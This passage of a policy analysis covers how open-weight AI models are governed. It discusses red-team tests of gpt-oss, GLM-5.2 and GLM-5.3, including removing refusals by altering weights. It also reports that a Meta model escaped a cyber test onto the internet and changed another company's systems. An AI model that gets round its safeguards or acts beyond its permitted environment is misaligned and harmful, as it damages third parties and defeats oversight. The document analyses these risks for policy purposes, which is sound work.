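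OpenAI gave gpt-oss extra training but compared it with other open models in their released form, so the comparison probably understated those models' worst-case abilities. This would tend to exaggerate how much gpt-oss added. However, a better-equipped attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) recommends that vendors specify an attacker's skills, knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before testing. OpenAI specified several of these, so readers can see that its conclusion does not cover, for example, a state with far more money. Zhang also quotes the researcher David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that existing tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

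All these comparisons date from August 2025, and newer models have since overtaken both gpt-oss and the models OpenAI compared it with, so the result is more dated than the method. OpenAI could release gpt-oss because the model was not capable enough to be very dangerous even without its safeguards, but that argument gets weaker as open models improve. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might eventually reach High capability.

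Other developers still reason in a similar way. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) judges that the Beam model's knowledge of chemistry is comparable to that of other open-weight models and does not go beyond general public science. It also takes into account the practical obstacles to making a chemical weapon. If the claim about public science is right, it is a more durable argument than the comparison with other models, whose abilities keep rising.

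### Models that hardly refuse

An open-weight model may lack safeguards even before anyone downloads it. The nonprofit SaferAI found in 2026 that Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or sensitive biology tasks it was set. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber tests on it. SaferAI put GLM-5.2's cyber and biology capabilities only a few months behind those of Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

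SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 through a hosted service without altering the weights. The test therefore measured what users could get without tampering, and does not show how long a stronger safeguard would have lasted. The result also shows that hosting a model does not protect anyone unless the host adds effective controls.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had more mixed findings on the same model. GLM-5.2 would help develop cyberattacks, and it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models did. But it seemed harder to trick than other Chinese open-weight models when CAISI tried to get around its safeguards with cleverly worded requests. CAISI warns that this result is weak evidence about downloaded copies, whose users can get around the safeguards anyway.

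Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI delayed publishing the weights of its next version, GLM-5.3, for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. Irregular later tested the official download on 13 simulated multi-stage cyberattacks. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

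After the two-week delay, the published model still attempted every attack that Irregular set it. This doesn't prove that the delay achieved nothing, because Z.AI may have fixed other problems or deliberately allowed security work that defenders also need.

Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3 and found that relatively simple techniques bypassed its safeguards. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that Anthropic's researchers weakened the model's refusals by altering its weights, and that the model could still do most of its normal tasks. Anthropic competes with Z.AI and sells only closed models, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. But OpenAI found much the same when it altered its own model, gpt-oss.

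### How far open models trail closed ones

Weak safeguards matter more as open models become more capable. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that two open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. Semafor reported the estimate in August in *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

The estimate covers two models and one area of risk, so it can't be applied to open models in general or to biology. A lag in months also reduces many skills to one number. An open model may match a six-month-old closed model on most tasks and still fail at the few that matter most to a serious attacker.

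Other measurements from 2026 show how much the gap depends on the test. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes a joint American and British evaluation of Kimi K3, another open-weight model, on ExploitBench. This benchmark tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Its most severe outcome is "arbitrary code execution", where an attacker can run any program on the target. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* compares GLM-5.3 with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's closed flagship.

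| Open-weight model | What the testers measured | Open model | Closed comparison | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GLM-5.2** | Overall ability | Similar to the closed model | GPT-5.2, released December 2025 | CAISI |
| **GLM-5.2** | Cyber ability | Similar to the closed model | Claude Opus 4.6, released February 2026 | CAISI |
| **Kimi K3** | Arbitrary code execution on 41 ExploitBench tasks | None | Average of 20 for the best closed models, with safeguards off | *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* |
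| **GLM-5.3** | Complete attacks in 410 ExploitBench attempts | 50 | 56 for Claude Mythos Preview | Kumari |
| **GLM-5.3** | Irregular's simulated attacks | 3 of 13 | 9 of 10 for GPT-6 Astra, on a different set | The Straits Times |

Kimi K3 looks far behind the closed models in one ExploitBench test, and GLM-5.3 looks almost level in another. The testers evidently used different models, conditions or ways of counting, since the closed models in the first test did much better than Mythos Preview did in the second. The results therefore don't show that open models closed the whole gap in a few weeks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which includes CAISI, estimated that GLM-5.3 trailed the leading American systems by about four months.

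Zhang cites a longer estimate of the gap, six months to a year, from the research institute Epoch AI. That estimate covers general capability and predates these models.

A lag between closed and open models gives defenders time to use a powerful model before attackers can download a similar one. According to SecureWorld's *Alert*, Anthropic's selected partners used its restricted Mythos model to find more than 10,000 serious software flaws by late May 2026, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. The lag also lets governments use today's closed models to forecast roughly what open ones may soon be able to do. Irregular noticed that GLM-5.3 was following a progression it had already seen in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2.

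Defenders get only part of the gap between closed and open models. Suppose a vendor finishes a closed model in January, gives defenders access in March, and an equally capable open model appears in June. The models are five months apart, but defenders have only three months to find the flaws, write fixes and persuade everyone to install them. A hospital that can't easily take its equipment offline may still be exposed when the open model arrives, and an organisation the vendor didn't select as a partner may get no early access at all.

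A lag between closed and open models also doesn't make the eventual open release safer. Once an open model has caught up with a dangerous closed one, a six-month delay doesn't limit what people can do with it. A few months to prepare would help much less in biology, where a society may need years to improve its defences, than in software.

### When a closed model's safeguards fail

Closed models have unreliable safeguards too. In OpenAI's gpt-oss biology tests, Wallace and colleagues allowed for this by comparing the altered model with a version of o3 that did not refuse. They used that version to estimate what an attacker could extract from o3 by manipulating it or by splitting a harmful request into innocent parts. O'Brien's team expects filters on a hosted service to stop many attacks but not all.

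A vendor can still disable a model after launch if it has not released the weights. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a safeguard that sent risky security questions to a safer fallback. Three days later, according to SecureWorld, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to disable Fable 5 and a related, more restricted model, Mythos 5, for all users worldwide. The department cited a reported way around the safeguards and broader concerns about foreign access. Anthropic complied within hours.

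Z.AI could not have obeyed such an order for GLM-5.3 once people had downloaded it. A closed vendor can also respond more narrowly, for example by suspending one account.

This power has drawbacks and limits. The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cut off defenders along with everyone else, whereas a company running its own copy of an open model could have continued. A hosted model is safer in this respect only if the vendor notices the problem and is willing to act, and Anthropic failed to notice a gap in its classifiers for eleven months. Even then, an attacker keeps any information they obtained before the vendor intervened.

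### Capability, misuse and added harm

These tests measured what models can do under controlled conditions, and none involved a real attack. Irregular used simulated networks, Anthropic ran GLM-5.3 in isolated environments, and most of the biology tests for gpt-oss used harmless questions in place of dangerous ones. A model that completes three of 13 simulated attacks is a reason for concern, but real targets have staff who may notice an intruder, and a biological attack requires materials and laboratory work that a model cannot supply.

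Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They also cite research that found open-weight models modified for malicious tasks, and say that people have disabled the safeguards in thousands of open text models by training them further.

The last figure shows that safeguards often don't survive, but it doesn't show how many users intend harm. People may want a model with fewer refusals for fiction, security research or politically sensitive questions. For example, Wallace and colleagues list an "uncensored" version of DeepSeek R1 that the search company Perplexity published openly.

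Proving that the release of a model's weights added harm takes more than proving that someone misused the model. If investigators found an altered open model on the computer of someone who broke into a bank, they could show that the release had made the break-in possible only with evidence that the attacker lacked the skill to do it alone and could not have got the same help from a hosted model or another tool. The laboratory results for GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and gpt-oss provide no such evidence for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

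The case is much stronger for abusive images, because the model produces the harmful material itself. Even there, offenders' preference for open models does not show how much less material they would make without them. Some would turn to other tools, although a hosted service could detect some of their requests and close their accounts.

Added harm is also hard to find when people run a model privately, because no vendor has records of that use to search. Investigators usually have to recover the attacker's machine or find traces of the model in its output. The small number of proven cases is therefore weaker evidence of safety for open-weight models than it would be for a hosted service with good monitoring.

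## Which legal duties open models should carry

Investigators can rarely prove how much harm a published model has added, and if legislators waited for such proof, people would have copied the weights before a law passed. Legislators therefore have to decide in advance which duties vendors of open-weight models should have. They could impose the same duties on all vendors of equally capable models, relax the duties to protect open development, or write different duties because open-weight vendors have less control over their models.

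### Equal, lighter or different duties

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) compares two versions of a Meta model to argue that open models should carry the same duties as closed ones. During a cybersecurity test, the closed Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet because of a testing firm's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason why publishing them should excuse Meta from checking whether the new version might do the same. Many people who download a model will use it unmodified, so its original faults can cause harm.

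The main objection is that testing a model with its safeguards in place reveals little about a copy without them. MacCarthy replies that people can also defeat a closed model's safeguards, by fine-tuning it or by training another model on its outputs (distillation). This understates the difference between open and closed models, because a company hosting a closed model can look for both and close the account. His argument works better for accidents than for deliberate misuse. A useful test for deliberate misuse has to start from an altered copy, as OpenAI's did for gpt-oss.

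MacCarthy also wants governments to ban models that fail. Critics say that a ban would stop only law-abiding users, since published weights spread around the world in minutes. He answers that bad actors would still need a site such as Hugging Face or a cloud company such as Amazon, both of which are subject to American law. His answer seems right for the largest models, which need a lot of hardware, but much less so for a model that runs on a laptop.

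Supporters of lighter duties stress what defenders would lose under stricter ones. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter, accepts that developers can't control released weights and that altered versions are hard to trace, but argues that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. Hugging Face faced this problem in July 2026, when safeguards on frontier models blocked its requests to analyse the attack by OpenAI's agents. According to Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, Hugging Face completed the analysis on its own servers with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model.

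An opinion article in the Washington Examiner supports mandatory transparency about serious security incidents, but opposes federal permits for publishing weights and indefinite liability for what unknown people build with them. The objection to liability is strongest for small developers. A university, for example, could hardly insure itself against everything strangers might do with its model for decades.

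The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* adds that written instructions are not the main obstacle to making a biological or chemical weapon, because an attacker also needs practical skill, a laboratory, materials and equipment. It also argues that an attacker can download a foreign model regardless of American law. The point about practical obstacles is fair for biology, although a capable model might supply some of the skill. It is much less reassuring about cyberattacks, because the code a model writes can itself be the weapon.

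Lighter duties for all open models would also benefit companies that don't need the help. A vendor with billions in revenue can afford to test a model before publishing it, and the results matter more because the vendor can't withdraw the model once it is published. Legislators could protect universities and small companies with a revenue threshold or a research exemption, without excusing large vendors.

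Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the United States to fund and buy more open-weight models. Hedlin expects these models to need different rules, because users can modify the weights and developers can't recall them. Such rules would shift the vendor's work to before release. For example, a law might require vendors to test what a retrained copy of a model can do, instead of requiring them to monitor accounts.

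Legislators might remove the duties an open-weight vendor can't perform and never add the replacements, which would unintentionally make the vendor's duties lighter instead of just different. The replacements could also be too heavy, if the tests they require cost so much that only the richest companies could publish a model.

### The European exemption and where it ends

The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products. The European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the text as amended to 27 July 2026, lists four main duties for their providers:

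- keep technical documentation, including the training process and evaluation results, and give it to the authorities on request
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training

An open-source provider is exempt from the two documentation duties. To qualify, it must use a free and open-source licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model. It must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use.

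These conditions are easier to meet than the Open Source Initiative's because they don't require vendors to publish the training code. But publishing the weights alone isn't enough to qualify for the exemption. A vendor could lose it if the licence restricts how people may use the model, as Meta's does for Llama.

The exemption only partly matches what outsiders can learn by downloading a model. Nobody can read the training data or the vendor's safety tests from the weights. The exemption sensibly keeps the duty to summarize the training data, but it removes the duty to document the safety tests.

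This matters less than it might, because the exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. The Act presumes such a risk when a developer uses more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train a model, and the Commission can also designate models below that figure. A common approximation for the number of operations is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, about the scale of Apertus, this gives:

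*6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴*

Such a model falls below the threshold, so its developers could use the exemption. A model trained with twice as much computing power would not qualify.

According to Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), the provider of a systemic-risk model must also evaluate the model, including by attacking it, and reduce any systemic risks it finds. It must monitor and report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. These duties apply even if the model has an open licence. The EU therefore lightens the duties on ordinary open models, which protects university projects, but does not exempt large vendors that release frontier models openly.

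### What the code of practice adds

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Following the code does not conclusively prove compliance, and a company that doesn't follow it must use other adequate means to show that it complies.

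Signatories to the transparency chapter agree to complete a detailed form about each model and keep every version of the form for ten years after the model goes on the market. They normally have 14 days to answer requests from companies building on the model. On the form, they state how the model reaches users, including through open-source repositories, and whether users get the weights. They also provide evidence of authenticity, such as a secure hash, which is a short code calculated from a file. Altering the file changes the code, so authorities could use it to tell the vendor's own release from a modified copy.

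Most of this information goes to regulators and business customers. The code only encourages signatories to consider publishing it, so a vendor can comply fully with the transparency chapter while telling the public little that is new. Like the Act, the chapter exempts open-source models unless they pose systemic risk.

The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of systemic-risk models and describes how they can assess and manage those risks. Signatories must protect a model's weights from theft until they publish or securely delete them. They must still assess the systemic risk of publishing the weights.

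The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, and ask a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

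A recall can't remove copies of an open model from private machines, so the Commission has the most influence before release, when the vendor knows that a bad decision could later lead to a fine.

People who modify a downloaded model usually don't have these duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says they become providers only in exceptional cases, and the code limits those providers' duties to the changes they made. This spares a small business the burden of compliance when it fine-tunes a model on its own records. But someone who removes a model's refusals with a little extra training may not count as a provider either. The original vendor can't control that copy, and the person who altered it may have no duty under these rules to assess it. Criminal law still applies to what people do with the copy.

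### Three state laws in the United States

California, New York and Illinois each regulate frontier model developers. All three laws place their heaviest duties only on large frontier developers, meaning companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Their computing threshold is ten times the EU's, so a model can count as a systemic risk in Europe and fall outside these laws entirely.

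New York's law changed considerably before taking effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaces the original article with a new one. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that she signed this final version on 27 March 2026. The new article brings several definitions closer to those in California's law and gives rule-making power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the revised scope and lower penalties.

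| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In force from** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| **What a large developer publishes** | A safety framework, and a transparency report with each new model | A safety framework and information about its models | The same as in California, plus a summary and redacted copy of each audit |
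| **Deadline for reporting a critical incident** | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours | 72 hours after it has good reason to believe one occurred |
| **Annual independent audit** | Not required | Not required | Required |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it sets capability thresholds, reduces risks, uses outside evaluators and manages its internal use of models. The company largely decides what the framework promises, but must then follow it. If it makes a significant change, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. xAI and Google DeepMind, which rewrote their voluntary frameworks in 2025 without clearly explaining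 why, would now have to give a reason.

With each new model, a large developer must also summarise its assessment of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must report to the state on the risks of using its models internally. A smaller company that trains a frontier model has lighter duties, such as publishing the model's intended uses and reporting critical incidents. Davis Polk describes a similar two-tier system in New York.

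Illinois requires an independent audit, which the other two states do not. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and that the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. These rules are clearer than the White House Accord's, which doesn't say who counts as independent. But the auditor mainly checks whether the company has complied with the law and its own framework, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass and still release a dangerous model.

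### When release form matters to the states

California's law has no exemption for open weights. It defines deploying a model as making it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which includes a public download. An engrossed version of the Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses nearly the same words. A vendor must therefore publish its transparency report by the time it releases the weights. In both texts, sharing a model mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment, so a vendor can start a staged release with selected testers before finishing the report.

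Some duties do depend on whether the weights are published. Both texts require developers to explain how they secure "unreleased" weights, which serves no purpose after publication. The duty to report a critical incident also begins only when the developer learns of it, and an open-weight vendor may never learn of an incident on someone else's server.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the New York governor's approval memo, which covers incidents involving a model that an unaffiliated third party has modified. A developer reporting such an incident may describe the limits of what it knows. This is sensible, since the developer can report what it knows without claiming to have records it lacks.

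These provisions adapt the law to open weights by requiring less of the vendor. The California and Illinois texts don't explicitly require the vendor to do anything extra before release, such as testing a copy after retraining. Regulators could argue that the laws already imply such a duty, because developers must assess the risks of deployment, which the laws define to include modification. An explicit requirement would be much easier to enforce.

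Under DeepSeek's policy, the baseline for dangerous information rises with each new model release. California's definition of catastrophic risk avoids this problem. It excludes information that people can already find in a similar form, but only if the source is "other than a foundation model". A vendor therefore can't dismiss a model's help with a chemical weapon on the grounds that another AI model already gives the same help.

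The definition is also narrow, covering only certain kinds of incident that could each kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The best evidence of added harm from open models concerns abusive images, which fall far outside it. Other laws punish people who make such images, but SB 53 doesn't require the vendor to assess how its model might help them.

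### Whether Congress will replace the state laws

By early December 2026, no federal statute had displaced these laws, but the administration had tried other ways to override them. An executive order in December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funds from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that would treat some state laws as invalid where they conflict with federal rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports the Electronic Privacy Information Center's view that neither the president nor the agency has the power to override state AI laws.

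Congress could settle the matter. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that it would also have required audits of large developers every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. In those respects, it was stricter than any of the three state laws.

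The two legislators then split the draft into separate bills. The frontier safety bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require companies to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent review. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Trahan's office expected the act to replace the frontier safety laws in all three states with federal rules.

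That plan has changed. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary, but not yet the full text, under which the federal law would set a minimum and states could keep more protective rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Democrats had won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) suggest in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that states may still move faster than Congress.

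Under a federal minimum, someone would have to decide whether a state's law on open models is "more protective" than the federal one, which could be difficult. For example, a state might require tampering tests before anyone publishes frontier weights. That rule would protect people from misuse but might also reduce the number of models that outsiders can inspect.

### Open models and the federal testing programme

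The federal government considered a stricter system before settling on its voluntary programme for testing frontier models. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* describes reports in May 2026 that officials might require government clearance for certain models, which one presidential adviser compared to the approval of medicines. The executive order that President Trump signed in June instead let companies choose whether to participate.

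On 4 August, officials told American AI companies at a closed meeting that the US testing programme would not cover open-weight models from Chinese competitors, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that open-weight models from American companies are exempt too.

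Officials gave only general reasons in public. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said the administration wanted to support American open-source AI and that the framework had to be flexible. He warned that formal regulation would harm the industry and "would be obsolete 48 hours after" the government adopted it. MacCarthy gives a more political explanation. Some officials had suggested restricting Chinese open models, and a campaign led by Nvidia and a group of smaller technology companies had persuaded the administration of the value of open AI.

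Cairncross's argument is a reason to avoid detailed rules for any model. It doesn't explain why a flexible, voluntary test would suit a closed model but not an open one. Chinese vendors pose a practical difficulty because they have little reason to give the American government their models early, but that difficulty doesn't apply to Meta or OpenAI.

The decision was a setback for Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who had called for mandatory government safety reviews of both open and closed models. Anthropic would benefit if its open competitors faced the same costs and delays, but its own models would also have to go through the reviews.

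The government can still test an open model after release, as it did with GLM-5.2, but by then it is too late to change the vendor's decision to release it. The exemption therefore removes the early test for the models where it matters most.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a separate regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, an industry-run body that oversees American brokers. In September the administration turned instead to the White House Accord, which gives the government no right to test an open model before release.

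### Guidance and state power in China

Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China, so the duties their vendors face at home matter in other countries too. In September 2025, a Chinese national standards committee issued the second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which recommends how developers and users should manage risks. The framework is guidance, and ignoring it carries no penalty of its own. China's regulation on generative AI is binding, but it mainly covers services that companies offer to the public in China. A company that publishes weights for people to run elsewhere therefore faces few explicit duties over what the model could help them do.

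Chinese official statements support both openness and control. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source and for ensuring that AI remains secure and controllable. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that the government hasn't yet decided how to balance the two.

The legal texts don't show the full extent of the Chinese government's power. Webster is certain that officials could stop a company from releasing weights, "whether through legal or other means". He infers that they didn't regard the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. In Europe, a vendor can read the Act to learn roughly what the Commission may ask of it, whereas Chinese officials could tell a vendor not to release its model even if it had followed every published rule.

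Webster thinks political dissent is unlikely to provoke such an instruction, because the authorities already monitor online activity closely. A serious cyberattack or a demonstration that a model could help create a pathogen seems more likely to prompt one. Officials may also expect American companies to encounter new dangers first, which would give China time to react. But that time is short if leading open models trail closed ones by only a few months.

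### Antitrust protection in exchange for open releases

In October 2026, the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, proposed a way to encourage open releases, which the laws and programmes above either regulate or leave alone. Leading AI companies want Congress to protect them from antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, so that they can work together against security threats and the copying of their models. The Institute would limit this protection to companies that commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. Each model would have to pass an independent risk evaluation before release.

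The Institute's main concern is Chinese influence. It cites Hugging Face figures showing that Chinese open-weight models made up 41 per cent of downloads between February 2025 and February 2026, compared with 36.5 per cent for American ones. American open releases come irregularly, so a company that builds a product on one can't plan for its successor. A release schedule would help companies plan, and could also give researchers a regular supply of recent models to inspect.

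The proposal is attractive as a safety measure because it puts the evaluation before publication and gives vendors something valuable in return for accepting an outside judgement. Vendors would also find it harder to use safety as an excuse for keeping every model closed, because someone else would decide whether a model had passed.

But the schedule and the evaluation could conflict. Suppose a company must publish a model every six months and its next model fails the evaluation. If the company then loses its antitrust protection, it and perhaps the evaluator will be under pressure to find that the model passed. If it keeps the protection without publishing anything, it could repeatedly submit models that are unlikely to pass. A workable law would have to let the company publish a safer or older model instead, and have someone other than the company choose the evaluator.

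The larger difficulty is the kind of model the Institute wants. It says releases must be good enough to beat the Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish, and unlikely to give away valuable intellectual property, and it concedes that this leaves a narrow range. A model that is more capable overall than every existing open model will often be better at something dangerous too, so releasing it adds more marginal risk than releasing a weaker one. A vendor might avoid this with a model that is better at office work and poor at biology, but it would be much harder to separate hacking skills from ordinary programming skills.

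The proposal is therefore most promising for older or specialised models. An American company could publish a model that is cheaper to run, better documented or harder to hijack than its Chinese competitors, but no more capable than the models people can already download. That would help customers and researchers, though it might not win over the market as decisively as the Institute hopes.

### One release under three sets of rules

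Suppose an American vendor with $20 billion in annual revenue trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. In March 2027 it publishes the weights worldwide under a permissive licence and offers no hosted version. The model's training compute is 30 times the EU threshold and three times California's, and the vendor is large enough for California's full duties to apply. The example assumes the federal exemption is still in place.

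| Duty | Can the vendor still perform it after release? |
|---|---|
| **EU:** notify the Commission that the model has crossed the systemic-risk threshold | Yes, though the deadline is two weeks after the vendor knows the model will cross it |
| **EU:** keep documentation and inform companies that build on the model | Yes |
| **EU:** maintain a copyright policy and publish a training summary | Yes |
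| **EU:** evaluate the model and reduce systemic risks | In part; it can keep testing, but can add safeguards only to later versions |
| **EU:** monitor and report serious incidents | In part; it can report only what it learns about |
| **EU:** protect the weights from theft | **No** |
| **EU:** withdraw or recall the model if the Commission asks | **No**, except for the official download and any copies that hosting sites agree to remove |
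| **California:** publish a transparency report | It must do so by the day of release |
| **California:** follow its own safety framework | Yes, unless the framework promises monitoring or repairs that need a hosted model |
| **California:** secure unreleased weights | **No**, for this model |
| **California:** report critical incidents within 15 days | In part; the deadline runs from the day it discovers the incident |
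| **California:** report on risks from internal use | Yes |
| **Federal programme:** give the government early access for testing | No such request applies, because open-weight models are exempt |

The federal row would be less certain if the vendor had first offered the model as a hosted service and published the weights a few months later. It is unclear from the reports of the August meeting whether the plan to publish would exempt the model from the start. If it did, a vendor could avoid the early test by promising to publish the weights later.

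A vendor that publishes a model's weights could unknowingly breach California's requirement to follow its own framework, with a penalty of up to $1 million. Many frameworks assume that the company will monitor accounts and quickly repair broken safeguards, and the breach could occur if the vendor's framework promises this for all its models. The vendor could avoid the breach by changing the framework first, but California allows it 30 days to publish and explain the change, so people could be copying the weights for a month before the public learns why the vendor dropped the promise. Legislators could close this gap by requiring the vendor to publish any such change before it releases the weights.
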